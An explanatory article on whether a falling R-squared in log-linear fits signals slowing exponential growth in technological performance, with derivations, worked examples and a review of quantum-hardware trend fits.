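# R-squared as a sign that exponential growth in performance is slowing

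## What does R-squared measure when growth is plotted on a logarithmic scale?

R-squared, also called the coefficient of determination, describes how closely a line follows a set of data points. For the fits discussed here it runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 every point lies on the line. Researchers studying technological progress often use it because many measures of performance, such as transistors on a chip or bits of storage per dollar, have grown roughly exponentially for decades, and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The best-known case is Moore's law, which goes back to Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about integrated circuits. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fits the same kind of line to the length of the tasks those systems can complete.

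R-squared is high when the points lie close to a line, so some people treat a fall in R-squared as a sign that growth is slowing. Whether that works depends on how R-squared is calculated.

### From exponential growth to a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, write the performance of a technology as

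$$P(t) = P(t_0)\, e^{k(t - t_0)}$$

where $k$ is the rate of improvement. If $k$ is constant, performance rises by the same percentage every year. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ln P(t) = \ln P(t_0) + k(t - t_0)$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $k$. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000.

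The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is $\ln 2 / k$, or about $0.693/k$, where $k$ is the slope in natural logarithms. If the logarithms are base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope.

Real measurements scatter around the line, so the analyst needs a rule for drawing it. The usual rule is least squares. Write $Y_t$ for the logarithm of the value in year $t$, and choose the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ that make

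$$\sum_t (Y_t - a - b\,t)^2$$

as small as possible. The result is a log-linear fit. The gap between an observed $Y_t$ and the fitted $\hat{Y}_t = a + b\,t$ is the residual for that year. Because the scale is logarithmic, a residual is really a ratio: in base 2, a residual of +0.1 means that the observed value is about 7 percent above the line.

R-squared compares the residuals with the spread of the data:

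$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Y_t - \hat{Y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Y_t - \bar{Y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the logarithms. The denominator is the error from ignoring time and guessing that average every year, and the numerator is the error that remains after fitting the line. For a single straight line, R-squared is also the square of the correlation between the logarithm and time, which is why some papers write it as r². The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, since changing it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same constant.

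### Seven years by hand

In an invented example, a machine's yearly performance measurements are 10, 23, 45, 72, 150, 370 and 620. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit is one doubling.

| Year | Value | Logarithm (base 2) | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.322 | 3.405 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 23 | 4.524 | 4.391 | +0.133 |
| 3 | 45 | 5.492 | 5.377 | +0.115 |
| 4 | 72 | 6.170 | 6.363 | −0.193 |
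| 5 | 150 | 7.229 | 7.350 | −0.121 |
| 6 | 370 | 8.531 | 8.336 | +0.195 |
| 7 | 620 | 9.276 | 9.322 | −0.046 |

To calculate the slope, we number the years from −3 to +3, with the middle year as 0. We then multiply each logarithm by its year number, and the products sum to 27.615. The squared year numbers sum to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.986 doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1.014 years, a little over twelve months. The yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 0.986, or 1.98. The line passes through the average logarithm, 6.363, in the middle year.

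The squared residuals add up to 0.130, and the squared deviations from the average add up to 27.366. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.130/27.366 = 0.995.

That R-squared is very high for data that don't follow the line especially closely. Year 6 was about 15 percent above the line (370 against a fitted 323), and year 4 was about 13 percent below it (72 against 82). The score is high because misses of 15 percent are very small compared with the 62-fold rise in performance over six years.

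A straight line fitted to the raw values instead of their logarithms has an R-squared of only 0.79 and predicts a value of minus 97 for the first year. An R-squared quoted for a growth trend therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale was used.

### The case for R-squared as an alarm

The strongest version of the argument compares steady growth with growth that stops. Steady exponential growth with modest noise gives a straight line on the logarithmic scale and an R-squared close to one. If the growth rate then drops to zero, the logarithm goes flat, and no single straight line can fit both the climb and the plateau. The best-fitting line runs above the data at both ends and below them around the bend, so the residuals grow and R-squared should fall.

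The method is also practical. Forecasters who have fitted a trend already have its R-squared. Because R-squared has no units, they can use it to compare batteries with microchips. They don't have to guess the limit of performance or the shape of the slowdown, and anyone can recompute R-squared when a new year's figure arrives.

If steady growth with little noise always gives a high R-squared, then a low R-squared shows that growth was unsteady or that the noise was large. To conclude that growth has stalled, the forecaster must also rule out noise and every other kind of bend, including the one that appears when growth speeds up. The converse, that a high R-squared shows growth was steady, does not follow and needs a separate argument.

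### Description, explanation, forecast

Much of the confusion about R-squared comes from people using one number for three jobs: to describe past data, to argue that the underlying process is exponential, and to argue that growth will go on. The three correspond roughly to a distinction that Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, drew between descriptive, explanatory and predictive modelling. (Shmueli's explanatory models test theories about causes, which asks for more than establishing the shape of a curve.)

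The safest use of R-squared is to describe the data. An R-squared of 0.995 means that one constant growth rate summarises the seven invented years well. Woo and Magee interpret the statistic this way when they list R-squared for 11 technologies, from 0.78 for CT scanners to 0.99 for camera sensitivity. They take a high value to indicate that the estimated yearly rate summarises the observed progress. R-squared does not measure how fast that progress was. Tractor engines improved at under 3 percent a year and wireless data transmission at 26 percent, but both have an R-squared of 0.84.

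R-squared can be fairly high even when growth has slowed a lot. Woo and Magee's 13 data points for CT scanners give an R-squared of 0.78 for 1971 to 2006, a value that many people would accept as a decent trend. Yet the growth rate they report falls from 181 percent a year for 1971 to 1976 to 85 percent for 1971 to 1985 and 37 percent for the full period. Using the formula above, the doubling time rises from about five months to ten months and then to 23 months. The estimate for 1971 to 1976 is rough because it rests on only some of the 13 points.

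CT scanners were the extreme case. Woo and Magee tested whether the technology underlying 18 products generally improved more slowly as each product spread through its market, and found no general slowdown (p-values of 0.41 and 0.91 on two tests). However, their "early" and "later" windows start in the same year, so the later rate includes the early years, which dilutes any slowdown.

A high R-squared is not enough to show that a process is exponential, because different processes can produce nearly the same line. Most of the literature assumes that the logarithm follows a fixed line with temporary errors around it, and fits that line by least squares. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) argues instead for a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Without noise, the two models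 give the same straight line, so the straightness of a plot is weak evidence for either.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, favour the random walk for long records. They add that short stretches of such a noisy exponential can temporarily look like S-curves, which start nearly exponential and then level off. If they are right, a bend in a short record may reflect only accumulated shocks.

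A more basic problem with judging shape by R-squared is that the formula squares the residuals and adds them up, which discards their order. The order matters because a stall would tend to produce a run of negative residuals, then a run of positive ones, then negative ones again. In the worked example the signs run minus, plus, plus, minus, minus, plus, minus, with no obvious pattern. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, treats plots of the residuals as the main check on whether a model has the right form, and a formal test as a supplement when the plots leave doubt.

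Forecasting is the most ambitious use of R-squared, and the one that the statistical literature warns against most directly. Technology forecasters often extrapolate trends, which Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe as fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and a high R-squared may not identify one. Researchers usually report R-squared to show explanatory power, and Shmueli calls it a "common misconception" that predictive power follows from explanatory power. Measures calculated from the same data as the fit also tend to overstate predictive accuracy. Shmueli recommends judging a forecast on data that was not used to fit the curve.

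MathWorks' *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* (2024), a blog post prompted by the finals of a high-school modelling competition, says that R-squared measures the proportion of variation that a model predicts and is unsuitable for anything else, including extrapolation. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), a review of quantum hardware, gives a similar warning about its own R-squared values.

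For example, suppose the invented machine hits a physical limit in year 8. The R-squared for years 1 to 7 is still 0.995, the same as if growth had continued. The limit can affect R-squared only if the fit includes later years, and by then growth has already begun to stall.

### Twenty-eight technologies

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) is the most cited use of R-squared across many technologies. It uses performance records for 28 technological domains, each a set of artefacts that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. The rates of improvement range from 3.1 to 65 percent a year, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), which applies the results to business strategy. Yet in all 28 domains, the logarithm of performance against time gave an r² above 0.7.

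Magee and colleagues asked whether time or effort, which could be measured by cumulative production, revenue or patents, is the better guide to progress. The two are hard to separate when effort grows exponentially. If performance grows at rate $k$ and effort at rate $g$, performance is a power of effort, with exponent $k/g$. They found this relationship, Sahal's equation, quite accurate whenever all three relationships (performance with time, effort with time, performance with effort) had an r² above 0.7. The fits against patents often fell short of that threshold, with an r² below 0.5 in nine domains. The exponent for time stayed the same whichever measure of effort they used.

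In an earlier working paper of the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) concluded that Moore's law describes long-term technological change better than experience curves do when the data come from many different designs. Experience curves, which relate performance to cumulative production, may work better for a single design made in a single factory.

So they used r² partly to check the quality of the fits and partly to compare explanations. By MathWorks' standard, the comparison is a misuse. It seems more defensible than the high-school cases because both fits explain the same quantity, the logarithm of performance, but it still compares only how well two lines match the past.

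Magee and colleagues said in the working paper that adequate screening requires confidence intervals from two statistical tests as well as r². In the 2016 version, they cautioned that the exponential relationship is "not perfect" even where r² exceeds 0.9, and that it is best to treat it as a foundation for more complex, nearly exponential relationships.

Data can meet a threshold of 0.7 and still depart considerably from steady exponential growth. If the seven-year example had the same slope but an r² of 0.7, the typical residual would be about 1.3 doublings, so observed values would typically be above or below the fitted line by a factor of roughly 2.4. That is more than a year's growth at the fitted rate, so the scatter could hide a year in which the technology did not improve at all.

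## How far does R-squared fall when growth slows or stops?

Both noise and a bend in the trend lower R-squared. To isolate the effect of a bend, suppose the measurements are evenly spaced and free of noise, and the logarithm of performance rises at a constant rate until growth stops completely. This is the largest slowdown possible without a decline, so if R-squared is ever a useful sign of slowing growth, it should be useful here.

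### The formula for a stall

Let the record run from time 0 to time 1, and let growth stop at time $c$, so that $c$ is the share of the record during which growth was steady. A 25-year record with 20 years of growth and five flat years has $c = 0.8$. The logarithm of performance is then

$$Y(t) = g\,t \ \text{ up to time } c, \qquad Y(t) = g\,c \ \text{ afterwards}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate before the stall.

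R-squared is here a squared correlation, which Shalizi (2015), in *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, a set of lecture notes on regression, writes as the squared covariance divided by the two variances:

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(t, Y)^2}{\text{Var}(t)\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. With many evenly spaced points, these averages are approximately simple integrals.

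First, the variance of time. The average of $t$ is 1/2 and the average of $t^2$ is 1/3, so

$$\text{Var}(t) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

Next, the variance of the bent series. The climb contributes $g c^2/2$ to its average and the plateau contributes $g c(1-c)$, which add up to $g(c - c^2/2)$. In the same way, the average of the squares is $g^2(c^3/3 + c^2(1-c))$, or $g^2(c^2 - 2c^3/3)$. Subtracting the square of the average leaves

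$$\text{Var}(Y) = \frac{g^2 c^3 (4 - 3c)}{12}$$

Last, the covariance. The average of $t \times Y$ is $g(c^3/3 + c(1-c^2)/2)$. Subtracting the product of the two averages, $\tfrac{1}{2} g (c - c^2/2)$, leaves

$$\text{Cov}(t, Y) = \frac{g\,c^2 (3 - 2c)}{12}$$

Putting the three together, both $g$ and the twelves cancel:

$$R^2 = \frac{c\,(3-2c)^2}{4-3c}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 1 - R^2 = \frac{4(1-c)^3}{4-3c}$$

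*Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection* (Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz, 2016) provides an independent check. It derives the exact squared error from fitting a straight line to a noiseless series with one kink. For a long record of $n$ points whose slope changes by $\Delta$, the expression becomes $n^3 c^3 (1-c)^3 \Delta^2 / 3$. Dividing it by the total squared deviations of the stalled series, $n^3 c^3 (4-3c)\Delta^2/12$, gives the same $1 - R^2$.

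The table also shows the fitted growth rate, which is the covariance divided by the variance of time, or $g\,c^2(3-2c)$.

| Share of record with growth (c) | Share at a standstill | R-squared | Fitted growth rate as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.50 |

A technology that has made no progress for the last fifth of its history still has an R-squared of 0.98. With no progress for the last half, it has 0.80, still higher than Woo and Magee's 0.78 for CT scanners. A noise-free series could stand still for 59 percent of its record before falling below the 0.7 that all 28 of Magee and colleagues' technologies exceeded. (This doesn't mean that any of them did so.)

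The formula does not contain the growth rate $g$, so R-squared falls by the same amount when a technology that improved by 3 percent a year stalls as when one that doubled every year does. The second technology loses much more growth.

R-squared falls so little at first because the loss depends on the cube of the flat share. When that share is small, doubling it multiplies the loss by nearly eight. The loss rises from 0.003 when a tenth of the record is flat to 0.020 when a fifth is. R-squared also falls slowly because the least-squares line tilts downwards when the plateau appears, so it stays fairly close to the flat points while fitting the climb only slightly less well.

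Shalizi warns more generally that R-squared can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the straight-line model is completely wrong. In one of his simulations, the true curve falls and then rises, yet the fitted line has an R-squared of 0.745. A long record of past growth meets the only two conditions he gives for a high R-squared: the best line has some slope, and the horizontal variable is spread out widely enough.

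### How many years does that take?

Forecasters wait in years, so it is useful to turn the shares into a detection delay. If growth lasted $T$ years and the standstill has lasted $s$ years, then $c = T/(T+s)$. R-squared depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $T$:

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{4 (s/T)^3}{(1 + s/T)^2\,(1 + 4s/T)}$$

If the forecaster raises the alarm when R-squared falls to 0.95, the equation gives $s/T = 0.40$, so after a twenty-year rise the standstill has to last about eight years. The formula assumes many closely spaced points, but the exact calculation for yearly data gives nearly the same answer, with R-squared at 0.957 after seven flat years and 0.946 after eight.

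The delay for other thresholds and other lengths of past growth, in years of complete standstill, is:

| R-squared that raises the alarm | After a 10-year rise | After a 20-year rise | After a 40-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.80 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Suppose performance doubled every two years for twenty years, growing about a thousandfold, and then stayed flat. R-squared would take eight years to fall to 0.95, and by then performance would be 16 times lower than the old trend implied. Anyone comparing the newest figure with the old trend line would have noticed the gap long before.

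A stricter threshold shortens the delay. At 0.99, the delay after a twenty-year rise is 3.6 years, by which time performance is a factor of about 3.5 below the old trend. But this threshold is usable only if R-squared is normally well above 0.99 during steady growth, and ordinary measurement noise often prevents that.

The delay also grows in proportion to the length of the past record, which seems backwards, since more data about the old trend ought to make a departure from it easier to see. Writing the two parts of R-squared in years shows what goes wrong. For yearly data, the sum of squared residuals is approximately

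$$\frac{g^2\,T^3 s^3}{3\,(T+s)^3}$$

where $g$ is now the growth per year. If the rise was much longer than the standstill, this is close to $g^2 s^3/3$, so it hardly depends on $T$. The total squared deviations, however, are close to $g^2 T^3/12$. The extra decades of growth don't hide the bend in the residuals. They make the quantity that R-squared divides by much larger.

For example, if a record ends with five flat years, lengthening the rise before them from 20 to 40 years increases the squared residuals by 37 percent but makes the total squared deviations 6.7 times as large. R-squared therefore increases from 0.980 to 0.996, even though performance has been flat for five years in both cases.

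Part of the delay would affect any method, because a change in slope starts out small. A series that stops growing is only one year's growth below its old trend after one year. Baranowski and colleagues show that, for long records, how easily a change in slope can be found depends on the size of the change times the 3/2 power of the length of the shortest stretch between changes. For a sudden jump in level the power is only 1/2, so a change in slope is harder to find when the stretch is short, but detection improves faster as data accumulate. The length of the whole record affects their condition only through a logarithm, which grows slowly. Their method compares the change in slope with the noise rather than with all the earlier growth, so it doesn't have the proportional delay in the table.

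### When growth slows but continues

Most slowdowns are milder than a complete stop. Suppose that the growth rate halves at time $c$. The series is then the sum of two parts: a straight line with half the original slope, which a straight line fits perfectly, and half of the stalled series from above. The residuals are therefore half as large as in a stall and the squared residuals a quarter as large. Meanwhile the logarithm keeps climbing, which increases the total deviations in the denominator. The result is

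$$1 - R^2 = \frac{4c^3(1-c)^3}{1 + 6c^2 - 3c^4}$$

R-squared is 0.995 if growth is slow for the last fifth of the record and 0.973 if it is slow for the last half. It is lowest, at just under 0.971, when growth has been slow for about 58 percent of the record. R-squared rises again as the slow period gets longer than that, because the fitted line increasingly follows the slower rate.

If the growth rate halved after a twenty-year rise, R-squared would keep falling for about 28 years, reach 0.971, and then recover, so it would never reach the 0.95 alarm level. This is a large slowdown. If the doubling time goes from two years to four, performance improves 5.7-fold over the next decade instead of 32-fold, and R-squared is still 0.986 at the end of that decade.

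If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate for the last fifth of the record, R-squared is still 0.989. The lowest R-squared for a slowdown of this size is 0.89, whatever date it starts.

A speed-up can lower R-squared more than a slowdown of the same proportion. If the growth rate doubles for the last fifth of the record, R-squared is 0.987, compared with 0.995 if it halves. This is because reversing a record in time doesn't change its R-squared, so doubling the rate for the last fifth has the same effect as halving it after the first fifth. A forecaster who treated a lower R-squared as a worse sign would therefore worry more about the technology whose growth rate had doubled than the one whose rate had halved.

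### Fitting only the recent years

One remedy is to fit the line to a rolling window, such as the latest ten years, dropping the oldest year whenever a new one arrives. The same formula applies, except that $c$ is now the growth period's share of the window rather than of the whole record. The table compares the rolling-window fit with the whole-record fit for a twenty-year rise followed by a stall, again without noise.

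| Years of standstill | R-squared, whole record | R-squared, latest ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.950 | 0.398 |

When the fit covers only the window, R-squared falls to 0.95 after 2.9 years instead of eight. The delay no longer depends on how long the technology had been improving, because growth from before the window has no effect on the fit. This makes R-squared a much more reasonable way to detect a complete stall.

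*Linear Regression R2*, documentation from the charting firm StockCharts, describes how traders calculate R-squared over the latest 14 periods of a share price. In its example, R-squared stayed near 1 for several days during a steep fall in BlackRock's price, then dropped quickly to near zero once the price flattened out. This is a single chart chosen to illustrate the tool, so it can't show how often the indicator gives false alarms. It does show that a steady fall scores as highly as a steady rise.

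The window works less well for a slowdown. If growth halves, R-squared in a noise-free ten-year window falls to 0.971 after about six years and returns to exactly 1 by year ten. By then the window contains only growth at the slower rate, which is a perfectly straight line, so someone who first checked R-squared in year ten would see no sign of the slowdown.

Choosing a window length involves a trade-off, which researchers in economics and finance have studied for other purposes. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives a simple example with 500 observations whose average changes after the first 250. The latest 250 observations give the new average, while all 500 give a figure halfway between the old and new averages. If the observations were yearly growth rates, the longer window would give a rate that matches neither period.

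Shorter windows give noisier estimates, though. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) tests windows of 40, 80 and 160 observations on a simulated economy in which the slope of a relationship drifts over time. The estimates are erratic with 40 observations and smooth with 160, but the smooth ones lag far behind the true slope, and 80 works best. A straight line through two points always fits perfectly, so a two-point window has an R-squared of 1 whether or not growth has slowed.

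Some evidence suggests that choosing the window of data carefully improves forecasts. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports that, in simulations where the relationship broke or drifted, doing so lowered relative forecast error by at least 0.28 compared with using the full sample. When the relationship was stable, the two approaches performed similarly. This supports fitting recent data, but not watching R-squared in particular, because the gain comes from estimating the current relationship better.

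### What R-squared adds to the slope

Once the window has moved past the break, R-squared is just another way of writing a more familiar statistic. The t-ratio is the slope divided by its standard error, as University of Wisconsin's *Is the Explanatory Variable Important?* explains, so it measures how many standard errors the slope is from zero. Giles (2013), in *more on distribution of r squared*, shows how to write the F-statistic, which tests whether all the slopes in a regression are zero, in terms of R-squared. With only one slope, F equals the square of t, as Penn State's *Further SLR Evaluation Examples* points out. Combining the two gives

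$$t^2 = \frac{(n-2)\,R^2}{1-R^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R^2 = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + n - 2}$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the window. For a window of fixed length, R-squared rises and falls with the size of t and contains no other information.

A ten-point window with an R-squared of 0.95 has a t-ratio of 12.3. If growth halves and the scatter stays the same, the t-ratio falls to about 6.2 and R-squared to 0.83 once the window contains only the slower growth. If the data were cleaner and R-squared started at 0.995, the same halving would lower it only to 0.98. The slope halves in both cases, so it is a better measure than R-squared of whether growth has slowed.

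The t-ratio also tests whether growth is zero, whereas a slowdown means only that growth is lower than before. Shalizi stresses that this kind of test assumes a straight line and checks only whether it is flat. When the window straddles a break, the straight line is wrong, and the bend adds to the residuals and increases the standard error. A fall in R-squared during those years can therefore come from a lower slope, from the bend, or from both. A shorter window can also lower R-squared without any bend. In *R-squared*, Arnold (2016) fits a line to one dataset and then to a narrower part of it, and R-squared drops from 0.91 to 0.75 with almost the same error variance.

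R-squared doesn't fall all the way to zero even when the whole window is flat, because noise in the data always produces some slope by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected value for $n$ points is $1/(n-1)$, according to a proof in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025). That is 0.11 for ten points and 0.25 for five.

Individual windows vary a lot around these averages. The variance formula in Soch (2025), *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives the R-squared of a stalled window a standard deviation of 0.13 for ten points and 0.25 for five. Converting R-squared to a t-ratio shows that a stalled window exceeds 0.5 about 2 percent of the time with ten points and about 18 percent of the time with five. A forecaster who shortens the window to five years to get an early warning would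 therefore mistake a standstill for a moderately good trend in nearly one case out of five.

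## What else makes R-squared rise or fall?

The formula for a stall assumed data without noise, but real measurements scatter around their trend. R-squared depends on the amount of scatter, the length of the window and the choice of data. Any of these can lower R-squared while growth continues as before, causing a false alarm, or keep it high while growth slows.

### Noise and the length of the window

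Suppose the logarithm of performance rises at a steady $b$ doublings a year, and the measurements scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ doublings. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Truth About Linear Regression* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives R-squared for a straight line with noise. With time as the horizontal variable, it is

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\,\text{Var}(t)}{b^2\,\text{Var}(t) + \sigma^2}$$

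The numerator is the variation due to the trend, and the denominator adds the variation due to noise. Evenly spaced dates in a window of $T$ years have a variance of about $T^2/12$, so

$$R^2 \approx \frac{b^2 T^2}{b^2 T^2 + 12\sigma^2}$$

If a technology's performance doubles every year and a typical measurement is off the trend line by half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4), R-squared over ten years is 100/(100 + 3), or 0.97. Over three years it is 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75, even though the growth rate and the noise are the same. These values assume many measurements. With only a few, R-squared can be well above or below them.

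| Case | Doublings a year (b) | Window in years (T) | Scatter in doublings (σ) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Growth halves | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Window halves | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Scatter doubles | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.89 |

R-squared depends only on $bT/\sigma$, the total growth over the window measured in units of scatter. A forecaster who sees R-squared fall from 0.97 to 0.89 therefore can't tell from that number whether the growth rate halved, the window got shorter or the measurements got noisier. If the growth rate halves while better instruments halve the scatter, the changes cancel out and R-squared stays at 0.97.

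A simulation by the University of Virginia Library closely matches the formula. With a slope of 1.2 and the same random errors, narrowing the horizontal range from 1–10 to 1–2 lowers R-squared from 0.94 to 0.15. The formula predicts 0.94 and 0.16.

A wide window can also raise R-squared, even when the line describes the curve poorly. The Carnegie Mellon University notes fit lines to noisy points on a square-root curve, which keeps getting flatter, as in a gradual slowdown. Lines fitted to samples from three different stretches of the curve have R-squared values of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. A line fitted to all the points together has an R-squared of 0.96, although it isn't a good approximation to any part of the curve.

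### Why a speed-up scores the same as a slowdown

R-squared doesn't show whether growth slowed down or sped up. Reversing a record in time and then replacing each value by its reciprocal turns growth that was quick and then slow into growth that is slow and then quick. Each step only changes the sign of the covariance between time and the logarithm of performance, and squaring removes the sign, so both records have exactly the same R-squared.

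| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, slowing | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Machine B, speeding up | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |

Both of these invented machines improve 512-fold in six years, with a fitted growth rate of 1.5 doublings a year and an R-squared of 0.971. If each continues at its latest rate, machine A reaches 1,024 in year 8, less than half of the 2,261 that its fitted line predicts. Machine B reaches 2,048, more than double its predicted 928.

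The residuals show the direction of change, which R-squared does not. Machine A's residuals are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, and machine B's are the reverse. In year 7, machine A is 36 percent below its fitted line and machine B is 56 percent above its own.

### Outliers

One wrong measurement can lower R-squared as much as a long standstill does. Suppose a noise-free record doubles every year for ten years, except that someone enters the fifth value as one-eighth of its true value. R-squared falls from 1 to 0.91, while the fitted growth rate rises only from 1 to 1.02 doublings a year. A standstill over the last third of a long noise-free record lowers R-squared slightly less, to 0.93.

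If the error is in the tenth value instead, R-squared is again 0.91, but the fitted growth rate drops to 0.84. This error is harder to recognise, because a forecaster would expect a real slowdown to lower both the fitted growth rate and R-squared too. Only later measurements can show whether growth has really slowed.

An isolated point can also raise R-squared. For example, a technology might have one old measurement and then, starting twenty years later, ten yearly measurements that all equal the same much higher value. R-squared would be 0.87, even though performance did not improve across the ten recent measurements. It is high because the fitted line passes close to both the old point and the recent cluster, and the long gap between them accounts for most of the variation in time.

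### Mixing systems and changing the measure

Pooling unlike systems lowers R-squared by adding scatter unrelated to the pace of progress. Suppose two families of device both double in performance every year, but one is always ten times better than the other. An exponential fit to ten years of data, drawn equally from both families throughout, gives the correct growth rate but an R-squared of 0.75, even if every measurement is exact.

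The fitted growth rate stops being correct if the mix of families changes over time. If the first five years come from the better family and the last five from the worse one, R-squared is again 0.75, but the fitted rate is only half the true one. A new definition that cuts every later score tenfold has the same effect. If the new definition instead raises later scores tenfold, the fitted rate is 50 percent too high, even though R-squared is 0.96.

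Supercomputers are a real example of pooling. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey describes a study of the Top 500, an industry list of the fastest machines. From 2009 to 2019, energy efficiency doubled every 2.1 years for the top machine, for the top tenth and for the whole list, but R-squared went down "a lot" on the larger sets. The growth rate was the same, so the lower R-squared reflects the greater variety of machines. The same machine stays on the list for years as it slips down the ranking, so Koomey and his co-authors counted only its first appearance as a data point, in order to follow new technology.

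### Series that keep only record holders

Many performance charts show only the best result so far. Such a series can't go down, which makes progress look smoother than it is.

Tracking only the best result so far can raise R-squared even if a technology has stalled completely and each year's result is just random scatter around a fixed level. By Soch's formula, ten such results have an average R-squared of only 0.11. But the best result so far rises on average as more results come in. If the scatter is normally distributed, the average path of these records over ten years has an R-squared of 0.85 against time. If the scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the record rises by about 70 percent on average without any underlying progress.

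Some charts leave out years without a new record instead of repeating the old one. If performance stalls completely and no lucky result sets a record, these charts gain no points, so R-squared doesn't change. The warning sign is the growing gap since the last point, which R-squared doesn't measure.

Records can also be far from typical performance. *High-Precision Calibration Workflow Achieves Above 99.9% CZ Gate Fidelity* (2026) reports on a superconducting quantum processor with 72 two-qubit gates, the operations that link pairs of qubits. A chart of records would include only the best gate, which had a fidelity of 99.92 percent. The median gate had a fidelity of 99.25 percent, so its error was about nine times as large.

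### Fourteen trends in quantum hardware

Nearly all these problems appear in *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments*. Its author, François-Marie Le Régent, works at Pasqal, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms. He collected published experiments and fitted lines to the base-10 logarithms of four measures. T1 is how long a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, keeps its energy, and T2 is how long it keeps the phase of a superposition. Entanglement error is the error in linking qubits, and qubit count is the largest number reported in one system.

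The table lists all 14 fits. The last column gives the number of points in each fit, calculated from the published slope and standard error using the earlier formula for R-squared and the t-ratio. Because of rounding, some of these counts could be off by one.

| Measure | Platform | R-squared | Years to double (or halve, for errors) | Implied points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Semiconductors | 0.954 | 0.86 | 3 |
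| T1 | Superconducting circuits | 0.809 | 0.99 | about 23 |
| T1 | Neutral atoms | 0.122 | 5.89 | 5 |
| T2 | Neutral atoms | 0.880 | 2.38 | 4 |
| T2 | Ion traps | 0.860 | 1.92 | 4 |
| T2 | Superconducting circuits | 0.418 | 1.94 | 18 or 19 |
| Entanglement error | Semiconductor spins | 0.981 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Entanglement error | Ion traps | 0.952 | 2.40 | 8 or 9 |
| Entanglement error | Superconducting circuits | 0.933 | 2.56 | 6 |
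| Entanglement error | Neutral atoms | 0.889 | 2.30 | 11 or 12 |
| Qubit count | Semiconductor spins | 0.983 | 2.62 | 3 |
| Qubit count | Ion traps | 0.955 | 5.03 | 5 or 6 |
| Qubit count | Neutral atoms | 0.948 | 1.37 | 9 |
| Qubit count | Superconducting circuits | 0.877 | 2.58 | 5 |

The lowest value, 0.122 for the T1 of neutral atoms, doesn't indicate a slowdown. Le Régent attributes it to combining rubidium, cesium and strontium atoms, which have different characteristics. The fit also uses only five points, and five points of pure noise have an average R-squared of 0.25. It is therefore almost no evidence of whether T1 was improving, let alone whether the improvement slowed.

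He gives two reasons for the R-squared of 0.418 for superconducting T2. The data mix transmons, which are small circuits, with qubits stored in microwave cavities, and one experiment had an unusually short T2. Mixing can't fully explain the result, because the T1 data for superconducting circuits combine the same families and have an R-squared of 0.809. Much of the difference probably comes from the slope. T1 doubled about twice as fast as T2, and the noise formula implies that if T1 had grown at the T2 rate, with the same dates and scatter, its R-squared would have been 0.52 instead of 0.81.

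The superconducting T2 fit is more informative than the ion-trap T2 fit, which has twice its R-squared. The two fits have nearly the same doubling time and the same standard error, but the ion-trap R-squared of 0.860 comes from only four points. With so few points, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ion-trap growth rate includes zero. The interval for superconducting circuits corresponds to doubling times of roughly 1.2 to 5 years, so their improvement is fairly well established.

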